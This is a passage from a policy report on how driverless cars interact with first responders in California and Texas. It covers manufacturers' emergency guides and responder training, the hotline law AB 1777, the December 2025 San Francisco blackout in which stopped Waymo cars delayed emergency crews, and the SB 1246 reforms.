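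In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, Rivers reports. The company had sent out a software fix before it filed the recall. As with the school buses, the problem was staying stopped. A car may recognise a raised palm correctly and then, a few seconds later, give too much weight to a green light or to an officer who has turned to face someone else. The software has to store the instruction to wait and detect when it has been cancelled.

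Police also direct traffic with their vehicles. In a traffic break, an officer drives slowly across the lanes of a freeway to hold back the traffic behind. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) describes a San Francisco video in which a Waymo car tried to get around police cars that were doing this. Rivers adds that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. The software may have failed to recognise the manoeuvre and treated the police cars as slow traffic.

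### Alerts from the emergency vehicle

A fire engine can also carry a transmitter that broadcasts its position, speed and direction. The engineering body SAE International includes an "emergency vehicle alert" in its standard set of messages between vehicles. The engine can send the alert straight to nearby cars by short-range radio, or over the mobile network to a server that passes it on. HAAS Alert, an American company, sells fire departments a service that uses the mobile network and sends the alerts to navigation apps such as Waze.

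A digital alert would mainly give a driverless car more time to react, because it passes through smoke and around corners and can arrive well before microphones pick up the siren. It can also indicate whether a fire engine is travelling or parked at an incident, which the car's software would otherwise have to infer from camera images. With half a minute's warning, a car could turn down another street and avoid the engine.

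However, the alerts cannot replace the car's sensors. Only vehicles with the equipment send them, and a position error of a few metres can make a fire engine appear to be in the wrong lane. Alerts sent over the mobile network may fail in a blackout. The system also has to verify the sender, since a forged alert could clear a street. An engine's alert doesn't show where the crew has laid its hose or what an officer at the corner is signalling. The page on emergency vehicles in Waymo's 2025 guide describes how the car recognises them with its own sensors and doesn't mention alerts, so the case for their value to driverless fleets still rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

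### What San Francisco asked for in 2023

In October 2023 the city's fire, police and transport agencies wanted driverless cars to keep farther away from firefighters and their equipment, leave active scenes faster, and respond better to people directing traffic. These were among the requests to the industry listed in SFCTA's briefing. Cruise and Waymo had by then reported software improvements, but the city thought it was too early to know whether they worked.

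Three years later, there is still no good evidence that the companies have met the first request. The briefing gave no distance in feet, so it is hard to say what would count as meeting it. But in July 2026, a month after the Zoox car entered an active scene, NHTSA was still complaining about cars in such scenes. Waymo's cars presumably also yield to many sirens without anyone reporting it, though nobody outside the company has a count.

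The evidence on faster departure is worse. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) includes body camera video showing that a deputy constable had to get into an empty Waymo car and drive it out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building. San Francisco's 40-minute ambulance delay came during the December 2025 blackout, more than two years after firefighters asked for faster departure. They made that request with their worst days in mind, so a car that can leave promptly on most days does not meet it.

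The companies have come closest to success in recognising human traffic control. Waymo's cars passed the closed-course trials in 2024, but by November 2026 the company had found a fault in the same ability and sent a fix to the whole fleet. The next few months of street closures should show whether the fix works. A public test would show this sooner, and NHTSA is working on one. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in *SAE ATS Keynote* that the agency had invited companies to its research centre in Ohio to help develop tests of driving competence.

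## Manufacturers' guides and training for first responders

When a driverless car doesn't move out of the way on its own, the emergency crew has to deal with it, and they may never have handled one before. California therefore requires each manufacturer to write a first responder interaction plan that explains how to approach the company's vehicles, keep them from driving off and get people out. Manufacturers must also offer regular training to the police, fire and ambulance agencies in the areas where their vehicles operate.

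### What California requires in a plan

California has required these plans since it first allowed driverless testing in 2018. Waymo's first plan was 41 pages long, Digital Trends reported that year. The 2026 rules require much more detail, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing.

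In section 227.42(i) of its testing rules, the California DMV lists 15 items that the plan must cover. Several help a responder work out what the vehicle is and whom to call, including pictures of it, the conditions it can drive in, the duties of the remote staff and a telephone number for emergency response officials. For work at the scene, the plan must explain how to approach the vehicle, tell whether it is in autonomous mode, find its papers, disconnect the power, free passengers, fight a fire and get the vehicle out of the road.

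Under the California DMV's deployment rules, a company that applies for commercial deployment must submit a plan that meets the same requirements, sign it under penalty of perjury, and include a summary of at least two pages. The company submits the summary to the department with its application. The rules don't require it to give the summary to fire crews, who would probably find it more useful than licensing officials would.

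The California Highway Patrol gets the plan by email within 10 business days of the permit's approval. Local police and fire departments get a web address for it at least 10 business days before driverless testing starts. Before making a later change that affects how responders deal with its vehicles, the company must send a revised plan to the DMV and the Highway Patrol. An earlier draft from the DMV would have required companies to send revisions to every police and fire department in the area. Without that requirement, a local department may have to find the change on the company's website.

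The manufacturer must review its plan at least once a year and update it in light of traffic stops, emergency scenes and other incidents involving responders. The draft had called for quarterly reviews and required instructions for moving a vehicle when responders cannot reach the company's remote staff. The corresponding sentence in the final rule instead covers vehicles with an override system, which lets responders stop or move the vehicle themselves. Companies must still explain how responders can act "independently or in concert with" remote staff, but the rule no longer mentions cases where responders cannot reach those staff.

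The DMV weakened one other provision, on how a vehicle signals what it is about to do. The draft required an indicator that responders could see and understand, and that showed, among other things, when the vehicle "will remain stopped". The final rule requires only a light or display inside the cabin that shows when the autonomous technology is engaged. A firefighter about to step in front of a car mainly needs to know whether it will stay stopped, and a car with the technology engaged may either stay stopped or start moving.

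### Waymo's guide at the roadside

Waymo's March 2025 guide to the electric Jaguar I-PACE has 35 pages. A responder first has to recognise the car. It is white, with sensor housings on the front fenders and a large roof assembly with a blue band around it. A roof display may show a "W" or a passenger's initials.

Responders can then call Waymo's 24-hour hotline or scan a QR code on the front side windows with their phones. The company asks callers for their agency, the car's number or licence plate, and its location. Remote assistants pass these conversations to an event response team, which can confirm that the car will stay stopped and explain how to disconnect its power or take manual control. A roadside team can also come to the scene. Waymo's *California Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2024), dated three months earlier, does not mention the QR code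 or describe the teams, so an officer with that version might not know what the label on the window is for.

Responders need to be sure the car won't drive off before they work around it. It will not drive itself if an airbag has gone off, a door is open, the car is in Park or the parking brake is on. A red "P" on the controls shows responders that the car is in Park or the brake is on, but they cannot set either one themselves because those controls do not respond in autonomous mode. But they can open an unlocked door without permission or a telephone, so opening a door is probably the most useful instruction in the guide.

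Waymo's staff can unlock a car's doors remotely. Waymo tells crews to break a window if they need to get in at once, and to call the staff only if they have time and see no heat, smoke or fire from the battery. It also tells them to chock the wheels, since a car can roll even when it cannot drive itself, and to keep at least one door open until they have turned the car off or cut its low-voltage power.

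An open door also prevents the car from driving itself away, so a remote assistant cannot clear the lane until someone shuts the door. Waymo doesn't spell out this drawback. It hardly matters at a traffic stop, but at a fire, a police officer who opens a door to make the car safe and then goes back to directing traffic may leave the car blocking the next fire engine.

To take control, a responder calls the hotline or presses one of the disengage buttons on the steering wheel, which starts a call with staff. The responder gives identification and asks staff to authorise manual mode, then checks that it is on by trying to change gear.

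Crews find out whether anyone is inside by looking through the windows or asking Waymo, whose staff can talk to passengers over the car's speakers. After a collision, the car brakes to a stop and alerts the staff, who call 911 if the crash seems serious enough. The car carries two sets of registration and insurance papers in holders on the front sun visors.

The car has a high-voltage battery under the floor and two 12-volt batteries, one under the front hood for the ordinary electrics and one in the trunk for the self-driving equipment. To disconnect the 12-volt battery under the hood, the crew opens the hood, the trunk and every door, removes a trim panel, cuts a section out of two cables and covers the ends to prevent sparks. To disconnect the high-voltage battery, they lift the rear seat, remove a piece of foam, turn a key anticlockwise and take the key out. The guide does not explain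 how to disconnect the battery in the trunk.

This procedure depends on Waymo more than it seems to, because the trunk latch does not work in autonomous mode and a responder has to contact the company to turn that mode off. A crew that can't reach Waymo can still get to the cables under the hood, but only by departing from the written steps. The guide also lists the wrong page for the hood release. Page 19 covers the parking brake, and the picture of the release is on page 22. A firefighter wearing gloves might give up on the guide after turning to the wrong page.

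Much of the advice on rescue and fire comes from Jaguar Land Rover's pack for responders. A diagram marks in red the parts of the vehicle's body that rescuers must not cut. Rescuers must support the sills, the beams below the doors, while they cut elsewhere, and treat anything attached to an orange cable as high voltage. Waymo adds that the right rear roof pillar contains a hose that carries washer fluid to the roof sensors and may leak.

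According to Jaguar, crews can fight a small fire in the usual way if it has not reached the high-voltage system. A battery fire requires breathing apparatus and large amounts of water, although water will not normally get inside the sealed case. It can take 24 hours to put out, and crews may choose to let it burn while they protect what is nearby. Submersion does not make the car's body more dangerous, but anyone recovering the car needs protective equipment until the high-voltage system is shut down. Jaguar also tells readers to contact the emergency services if they see smoke coming from the battery, so it evidently wrote some of this advice for people other than firefighters.

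### Zoox, Tesla and trucks

Waymo's guide prepares a crew for only one company's vehicle. Texas also requires commercial operators to file an interaction plan, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' information sheet *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026). In February 2026, the list in the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) had 18 entries, including Waymo, Tesla and several truck developers. Zoox had separate plans for its robotaxi and its test fleet.

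Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) covers many of the same subjects as Waymo's guide and runs to at least 48 pages. It has separate appendices for Foster City, San Francisco and Las Vegas. It also includes a rescue sheet, a short document in a standard format that carmakers use to show crews where the airbags, batteries and cables are. Zoox tells responders to assume that anyone inside is a rider and not the company's representative, which may be a necessary reminder for officers used to questioning whoever is in the car.

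Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so a firefighter cannot drive it. Tesla launched its service with the Model Y, an ordinary production car. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car slowly, which Waymo's cannot do. A responder on the telephone should therefore ask Tesla to drive the car out of the way, but ask Waymo to propose a path or authorise manual mode.

Police also have to inspect heavy trucks at the roadside. In California, a truck operator's plan must describe how the vehicle will reach the inspection area and follow an inspector's directions. The operator must also certify that its remote staff will not move the truck during an inspection or traffic stop unless an officer directs them to. Bot Auto, a Houston truck developer, held day and night sessions with Texas troopers on a closed course, according to CDLLife's *Texas troopers help teach self-driving semi trucks how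 to recognize emergency vehicles*. The sessions gave the software examples of emergency vehicles to learn from and the troopers some practice around the trucks.

| Vehicle | Controls inside | Who may be aboard | What a responder should know first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Jaguar I-PACE | Steering wheel and pedals, usable once staff authorise manual mode | Passengers or nobody | An open door stops it from driving itself |
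| Zoox robotaxi | No steering wheel or pedals | Riders, who do not represent the company, or nobody | Nobody at the scene can drive it from a seat |
| Tesla Model Y | Steering wheel and pedals | Passengers or nobody | Remote staff may be able to drive it slowly |
| Driverless heavy truck | Usually a conventional cab | Usually nobody | It may be carrying a load, and police may need to inspect it |

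Even one company's fleet can include different models. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, the DMV approved an expansion of the company's service in November 2025 that included a second model, the Ojai. Waymo publishes a separate guide for the Ojai. The battery disconnect and the safe places to cut may differ between models, even if the telephone number is the same.

Instructions can also be organised by type of scene instead of by company. Trefz's Texas report, *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, sets out what responders need and possible ways to provide it. Texas researchers have since adapted crews' existing procedures for common situations to cover driverless vehicles, and have added a guide to recognising the vehicles and a list of company contacts. Instructions organised by scene should be easier to remember, because most of a car fire is the same whoever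 built the car. Someone still has to update the contacts and the guide's pictures as companies enter and leave the market.

### From the guide to the crew

Few responders will read a manufacturer's guide in full, so what they learn from it depends largely on how their departments pass it on. In August 2024 Waymo extended its Los Angeles service into Culver City, and the Culver City Police Department issued a short bulletin, *Waymo autonomously driven Jaguar I-Pace* (2024). It explains how to contact Waymo, ask for manual mode and find the car's papers. For emergencies, it refers officers to a copy of Waymo's guide in the watch commander's office.

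The bulletin includes a map of Waymo's service area but omits the instruction that an open door keeps the car from driving itself, which was in Waymo's guide by that December. Officers also read in it that the car will yield to emergency vehicles whichever way they are headed, whereas Waymo says in its guides only that it designed the car to yield "as appropriate". An officer who relied on the bulletin could step into the road expecting too much of the car.

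Paper copies can also go out of date. Zoox notes in its plan that "printed copies are not controlled", meaning the company does not track them or replace them when it revises the text. A watch commander's copy may be several versions old by the time someone needs it, and a crew without a signal cannot open an online copy.

Training is meant to make up for some of this. According to Waymo's *First Responders* web page, the company has trained more than 35,000 responders in person at more than 150 agencies. *Mga First Responder*, a partly Filipino version of the page, gives an earlier count of more than 18,000 responders at 75 agencies, in over 375 sessions. That is about 48 people per session, so if each session had one car, many attendees must have watched someone else open the door instead of practising it themselves.

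The programme has grown, and Waymo has staffed it with experienced people, including its manager, Rob Patrick, a retired California Highway Patrol commander. But the agencies trained so far are few compared with those that might one day need training. Texas alone has nearly 2,800 law enforcement agencies, according to TxDOT, the state's transport department. Waymo doesn't need to reach most of them yet, since it trains crews where it operates, but each new city adds departments that have to start from the beginning.

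Departments also lose the benefit of in-person training as staff leave. If a company trains everyone in a department once, and untrained recruits replace the 8% of staff who leave each year, about a third of the department will never have had the training after five years. The DMV's requirement for "regular" training should help, and companies must give the DMV the dates of their sessions and the names of the agencies involved. However, the rule doesn't specify how often training must take place or what share of a department must attend.

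An online course can reach new recruits more cheaply. The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety offices, released one with Waymo in December 2025. GHSA (2025) describes three free modules that responders and tow-truck operators can take at their own pace. The first introduces the cars and how they respond to emergencies, the second covers approaching and dealing with a car, and the third covers freeing passengers and disconnecting the battery. Those who pass a quiz can download a certificate.

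The association's spokesman, Adam Snider, told Smart Cities Dive that driverless cars are built differently from other electric or petrol cars and raise several issues of their own for responders. Those issues justify a course, but this one covers only Waymo's vehicles. The association links to material from other companies, such as Zoox and the truck developer Aurora. A certificate shows that someone could answer questions shortly after seeing the answers, not that they could secure a car on a dark street a year later.

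### What nobody has tested

When TÜV SÜD assessed Waymo's cars in December 2024, they could detect emergency vehicles and respond to officers' hand signals, according to *Waymo's robotaxis pass the first responder test* (Hawkins, 2024). Crews turn to the manufacturer's guide when those abilities fail or a crash disables the car, and a car that passes every recognition test may still be hard for someone unfamiliar with it to switch off.

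Hawkins called the evaluation independent. TÜV SÜD is a separate company with a reputation to protect, but manufacturers ordinarily pay commercial testers for the assessments they commission, so Waymo may have paid for this one. A fee would not make the findings wrong, but it would be a reason to publish the test conditions and the failures as well as the pass.

No published study appears to have compared trained crews with untrained ones at a scene or even in a drill. The known incidents are no substitute for such a comparison. Firefighters outside the Legion of Honor put a Waymo into manual mode in 2023, and a deputy constable in Dallas drove one away from the site of an explosion, but neither case shows whether training made the difference. Training would probably not have helped Truck 11 much in April 2023, because the crew had already reached a Waymo employee, who understood what they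 wanted, and the car still did not move.

A department could easily test how well the training works by parking a driverless car across a training yard and timing crews on a simple task, such as making the car safe or getting a passenger out. Some crews would have taken the course the week before, some a year before, and some never. The department could repeat the exercise with a second model and without the hotline. If the untrained crews did almost as well using one page of instructions, companies could spend less on classes and more on the page. If the crews trained a year earlier had forgotten most of the course, a single visit to each department would be a poor investment.

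Attendance would still matter even if the test went badly, because a training day gives a fire captain a contact at the company and lets the company hear what crews find confusing. Waymo credits police and fire agencies in its cities with helping to shape its guides. These benefits strengthen the relationship between the two organisations, but a count of 35,000 people who attended doesn't measure how fast any of them can deal with a car.

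### State approval from 2028

From July 2028, California's Commission on Peace Officer Standards and Training (POST) must write uniform guidelines for the training and written guidance that manufacturers provide, and approve both. The requirement comes from SB 1246, which became law in September 2026. POST may charge fees to cover its costs.

In an earlier version of the bill, which the California State Assembly analysed in June, POST would have written the guidelines for training in manual override systems, and the Highway Patrol would have approved the training. Giving both jobs to POST should at least save companies from having to satisfy two agencies with different ideas of a good course, but POST specialises in police work. It must also consult experts and create courses on commercial driverless vehicles for police officers, who will take them voluntarily. Firefighters, whose reports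 first brought the problem to the state's attention, need different skills, such as cutting into a car and handling a battery fire. POST will need fire departments' help to judge whether a manufacturer teaches those skills well.

Uniform guidelines could solve some of the problems with the present guides at little cost. POST could require every manufacturer to put the same few facts in the same order on the first page, starting with how to keep the vehicle from moving, and to include steps that work when nobody answers the phone. It could also have officers and firefighters who had never seen a model try to secure it using only the guide, and withhold approval until most of them succeeded within a set time.

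## Reaching a human at the company

Many of the steps in a manufacturer's guide for crews depend on someone at the company answering a call. Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. Six months before the rule took effect, during a blackout in San Francisco, a city dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's emergency line, mostly on hold.

### From the street to the car

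SFMTA told the CPUC that San Francisco's firefighters usually begin by approaching the car and trying to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's exterior speaker and microphone, and the company's staff try to reposition the car. If the staff can't, they may release the car to the firefighters, who move it themselves.

A crew too busy to contact the company itself can radio the city's 911 centre, where a dispatcher calls the company's hotline. Whoever answers has to find the right car and either instruct it or pass the request to a remote assistant. The assistant suggests a path, which the car's software follows or rejects. A firefighter's request may therefore go through three people, any of whom may be busy, before it reaches the car.

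With the voice link, the company knows at once which car the firefighter is standing beside. A dispatcher on the hotline has to describe the car, which is difficult when several identical cars have stopped at the same junction. But the crew can keep working while the dispatcher calls, and the hotline still works if the car has lost its connection.

Neither route guarantees that the car will move. Patrick Rabbitt, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, told city supervisors that crews cannot always reach Waymo by phone, and that when crews do get through, its remote staff sometimes cannot move the car, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

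### What must happen within 30 seconds

AB 1777, as enacted by California (2024), requires a manufacturer to keep a dedicated emergency line open, at no cost to public agencies, whenever one of its driverless vehicles is on a public road. A "remote human operator" must answer each call within 30 seconds. An official who uses the voice device in a car must also reach a human operator within 30 seconds of making the request.

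The operator who answers the hotline must have "situational awareness" of all the vehicles on the road, so a dispatcher should not have to start by explaining, for example, that half the traffic lights are out.

The 30-second limit applies only to answering the call. The operator must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs, but the law sets no deadline for any of these actions. An operator could answer after ten seconds, put the dispatcher on hold for an hour and arguably still comply. The word "or" may be another weakness, because a company whose operators could immobilise a car but not move it might argue that one of the three abilities was enough.

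The California DMV turned these duties into certifications that a manufacturer must make when it applies for a deployment permit or asks to change one. Its wording is looser than the statute's about who answers calls. The statute requires the operator who answers to be able to act on the vehicle, whereas the DMV asks the company to certify that "remote operations support personnel" will answer, and separately that it has such personnel who can immobilise or move the vehicle. The DMV defines remote operations support to include customer support and dispatching. A company could read this as allowing a call handler to answer in time and then put the caller in a second queue for someone who can help.

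That reading might fail if challenged, because the statute still applies. The DMV's rules also require every remote assistant to be able to follow first responders' instructions, stop a car in its path and keep it there.

For heavy trucks, the law requires the telephone line but not the voice device. Manufacturers must also monitor their driverless vehicles over a redundant communications network and tell the DMV what a vehicle will do if it loses its connection. These requirements matter in a blackout because mobile phone masts can lose power.

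The DMV may not renew, reinstate or expand a permit unless the manufacturer certifies that it complies. The manufacturer certifies its own compliance, but a 911 centre can check the claim by logging its calls to the company, as San Francisco's did during the blackout.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and Waymo's cars began to stop at junctions and in traffic lanes. Most of the times below come from SFMTA's filing, and the mayor's text message comes from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

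| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:18 p.m. | Dispatchers send firefighters to the substation. The first crew arrives two minutes later and has to move a Waymo car so that other units can get in |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for a call near Natoma and 7th Streets, and a stopped Waymo blocks it on the way |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff first call the hotline about the ambulance |
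| 5:32 p.m. | Dispatchers send firefighters to a burning building near Grant Avenue, and a Waymo blocks one of the units |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls the hotline about the car on Grant Avenue |
| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive about the same car |
| 5:53 p.m. | The dispatcher is still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service. City staff call again to ask when someone will come for the car blocking the ambulance |
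| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. A faster answer from Waymo might not have saved all that time, because nobody called the hotline until 14 minutes after the ambulance was dispatched. But 27 minutes after that call, city staff were still asking when help would arrive.

The first crew reached the Grant Avenue fire within four minutes, so the blocked unit was a reinforcement. But the city's emergency staff got no useful response when they asked the company for help through its official line, so Mayor Lurie had to contact its chief executive personally and kept sending him locations for about three hours. A fire captain in a small suburb probably would not have the chief executive's telephone number.

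Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls. They had little time to spare because the 911 centre received 3,978 calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, 58% more than usual, including calls to free people trapped in lifts and to check building alarms that the power cut might have set off.

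Waymo had six months' warning that its emergency hotline could fail when the city was busiest. On 8 June 2025, when the city had also opened its emergency operations centre, dispatchers called the company five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

Waymo had 829 cars in the area affected by the blackout, and it disclosed that they made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes in total. That is an average of nearly two stops per car, though some may have stopped repeatedly and others not at all. Accounts of the blackout often overstate the number of stopped cars. SFCTA's summary of a later hearing and KQED both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

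In 96% of those stops, the car eventually drove on without anyone retrieving it. The remaining 4% would be about 64 stops, which matches Waymo's count of 62 retrievals by its own roadside staff or tow trucks and two by first responders. SFCTA put the total at 63 or more. The city recorded at least four cases in which responders moved a car, so Waymo's count of two is probably too low.

### What Waymo said and what it withheld

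Three days later, Waymo explained the failure in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). It said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but may "occasionally" send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. During the blackout, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road for a response. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

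The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, which is evidence that the software could handle them. But if most of the 1,593 stops of more than two minutes happened at such junctions, the cars made a long stop at roughly one in five of them, a high rate for a check that Waymo described as occasional.

Philip Koopman, the engineer whose testimony San Francisco had cited in 2023, told Fortune (2025) that what happened during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The evidence mostly supports him. The cars that stopped to request help were working as Waymo had designed them to, but the company had not made sure that enough people would be available to respond, or that it would withdraw the cars if there were too few.

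At a regulatory conference in January 2026, Waymo representative Jack Stoddard said stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances" but declined to say how many cars had stalled or to give a timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). By mid-February, Waymo had given the CPUC its figures for cars, stops and retrievals.

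On 2 March, a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, held a hearing on the blackout. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, apologised and took full responsibility for the "communication gaps" on the evening of the blackout. Cooper told the supervisors that Waymo had updated its cars to handle dark junctions better, revised its procedures for power cuts and improved its ability to add staff during major incidents. According to SFCTA, the company had also given its hotline staff more training and was creating a system to decide which problems to deal with first.

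These changes address the right problems, but Waymo gave the supervisors little information to judge them by. It declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough staff to respond faster. Cooper could not say how many people the company had added to handle surges. According to SFCTA, Waymo also withheld the ratio of remote staff to cars. The known national average, about one assistant for every 43 cars, doesn't show how many people were available to help San Francisco's cars at 5:30 p.m. on 20 December.

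Many of the questions were about where the remote assistants work. The Voice of San Francisco reported that they were in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on people overseas in an emergency. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, replied that location had made no difference during the blackout. Jain was probably right, since connecting to someone overseas adds a tiny delay compared with the wait for a free assistant.

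After the hearing, Supervisor Myrna Melgar told KQED that Waymo's support was adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

### Why a surge overwhelms the staff

On an ordinary day, cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked lorry or a burst water main. If a company has 1,000 cars and each requests help once every four hours, it receives an average of 250 requests an hour. If the requests are independent, the hourly total will usually be within about 16 (the square root of 250) of that average, though it may differ by 32 on an unusual day. If an assistant takes three minutes per request, 20 assistants can handle 400 an hour, so they are busy about 60% of the time and a car seldom has to wait.

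A blackout causes many cars to request help at once. If each car now sends four requests an hour, the fleet sends 4,000 an hour to staff who can clear 400, and the queue grows by 3,600 an hour. The company would need 200 assistants to keep up, ten times as many as it has on duty.

The queue cannot keep growing at that rate, because a car waiting for an answer does not send new requests. If *C* is the number of requests the staff can clear in an hour and *r* is the number a moving car sends in an hour, the queue stops growing when *C*/*r* cars are moving. In this example that is 400/4, or 100 cars. The other 900 are stopped, and each waits about two and a quarter hours for an answer. More than half of the fleet would be stopped within the first 15 minutes.

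That formula does not include the size of the fleet, so with 5,000 cars and the same 20 assistants, 100 cars would still be moving and 4,900 would be stopped. A company that adds cars faster than assistants may notice no difference on normal days, when the assistants have time to spare, but the next blackout will leave more cars stopped in the road.

These numbers are only an illustration, since Waymo has not published how often its cars ask for help or how long an answer takes. The real event was milder, as nearly all the cars eventually drove on. But Waymo told supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed its answers to first responders who called the hotline, which suggests that some of the same people were handling both kinds of request.

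Stopped cars also block one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS) pointed to images of robotaxis doing this during the blackout. An assistant can't clear a line of cars by telling the third one to go while the first is still waiting. Someone has to decide which car should move first, which is hard if the company's system handles each car's request separately.

### Four ways to shorten the wait

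Waymo's main remedy is to reduce how often each car requests help. Its update alerts cars when an area has lost power, so they can make fewer checks before crossing junctions where the traffic lights are out. In the example above, cutting each car's requests from four an hour to one every three hours would bring the total down to about 333 an hour, which the same 20 assistants could handle.

However, the update also makes the cars less safe, because Waymo added the checks to catch mistakes. Some cars will now cross a dark junction when an assistant would have told them to wait. The update also addresses only one cause of requests for help. After an earthquake, cars might also ask for help with rubble, broken gas mains and crowds in the road. San Francisco's agencies are most worried about this kind of disaster. SFMTA reminded the CPUC of the fires that followed the 1906 earthquake and warned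 that stopped cars could block evacuation routes.

Giving first responders priority costs even less. With 20 assistants who each take three minutes per request, one becomes free every nine seconds on average. If each newly free assistant took any waiting dispatcher's call first, Waymo could meet the 30-second standard nearly every time, even while hundreds of cars were waiting. San Francisco made only 31 calls in five hours. If each had taken an assistant ten minutes, the calls would have used about 5% of the 20 assistants' time.

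Given this arithmetic, the 53-minute call is hard to excuse. The arithmetic also means that a company can comply with AB 1777 without being ready for a blackout. Giving the dispatcher priority would have gotten the call answered quickly, but the car on Grant Avenue would still have needed a clear path and an assistant who could find one. The other cars would have waited slightly longer, and some might have been about to block the next ambulance.

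Keeping a reserve of assistants to call in would cost less than always employing enough for the worst day, which would leave 180 of the 200 assistants in the example with nothing to do on most days. Jain told supervisors that Waymo already had "dynamic systems" for adding remote assistants when demand rises. On 20 December, those systems either added too few people or added them too late. Under the California DMV's rules, a company may assign a request only to someone it has trained and certified for that type of request, so it has to train its reserve in advance. It must also explain to the DMV how it decides how many assistants to have available, but the rules set no minimum number.

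A company can also take its cars off the road before the queue forms. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., more than three and a half hours after dispatchers sent firefighters to the substation. It then had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. But reports to the city peaked after the suspension. Many cars were presumably stuck already, and those that could still drive had to cross dark junctions to return to the depots, which could produce more requests for help.

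Withdrawal therefore works best early, but it is hardest to justify then because nobody knows how long the disruption will last. An hour into a power cut, the lights could come back in ten minutes or stay off all night, and a company that suspends its service every time will strand passengers needlessly. A trigger fixed in advance would make the decision easier. For example, a company could stop accepting new rides in an area once the average wait for a remote assistant passed one minute, and start parking its empty cars there once it passed two. Waymo knows how long its cars are waiting, so it could apply such a rule before the city calls.

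San Francisco wants companies to settle questions like this before the next disaster. SFMTA asked the CPUC to work with the DMV to require companies to write emergency operations plans suited to the size of their fleets and test them with local agencies. The tests would start with tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined disaster, and could include trials on the road. The agency said companies cooperate best with cities while waiting for a permit decision, which is a good reason to make the exercises mandatory.

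### What SB 1246 adds in 2028

Missy Cummings of George Mason University said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the San Francisco blackout showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote help. California's legislature took up the subject in SB 1246. Senator Dave Cortese, who wrote the bill, argued that first responders did not have time to wait for "understaffed remote operators". The law's main provisions take effect on 1 July 2028.

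Under SB 1246, manufacturers must have enough communications capacity for the maximum possible number of simultaneous remote sessions. This should prevent a surge from overloading the data links that carry video from the cars and instructions back to them. But Waymo blamed a backlog of requests waiting for people, rather than its data links, for what happened in December 2025. Extra network capacity is of little use if too few assistants are on duty to handle the sessions.

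An earlier version of the bill would have required manufacturers to employ enough remote staff to respond immediately to all calls and incidents, according to a July 2026 description by the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance. The official summary of the final law mentions immediate dispatch only for technicians sent to the scene. The law also requires remote drivers to be in the United States, but the summary does not extend this requirement to remote assistants, so it may not affect the overseas staff that Mahmood was concerned about.

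The notification duty could help more. If a fleetwide emergency or system failure may create a traffic hazard or impede emergency crews, the manufacturer must immediately tell the affected cities and their emergency dispatch centres the location and status of its vehicles. On 20 December, dispatchers had to learn about stopped cars one at a time, from crews who had already encountered them. With a current map of the stopped cars, a dispatcher could have sent the ambulance down another street at 5:14 p.m., and nobody would have needed to call the hotline.

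The committee worried that cities would receive too many of these notices. The version it analysed defined a fleetwide emergency as any event that affected, or could affect, several vehicles running on the same system, wherever they were, so three cars confused by one set of roadworks might have qualified. The final law covers only failures that may create a hazard or impede a response. This should exclude some trivial cases, but a cautious company may still report almost everything. Sending the notices as a live map on the dispatcher's screen would save time, whereas a telephone call for each stopped car would add work for a centre that was already handling 40% more calls than usual.

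The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, opposed an earlier version of the bill in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, objecting that it imposed arbitrary prescriptions instead of performance standards and contradicted both AB 1777 and the DMV's new rules. The preference for performance standards is sound, but it is also a reason to go further than AB 1777. The 30-second rule measures how quickly a company answers the phone, but an ambulance crew needs to know how soon the road will be clear. A limit on the time between the call and the car's departure would address that directly, and each company could decide whether to meet it with better software, more assistants or fewer cars.

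## Keeping vehicles out of an emergency area

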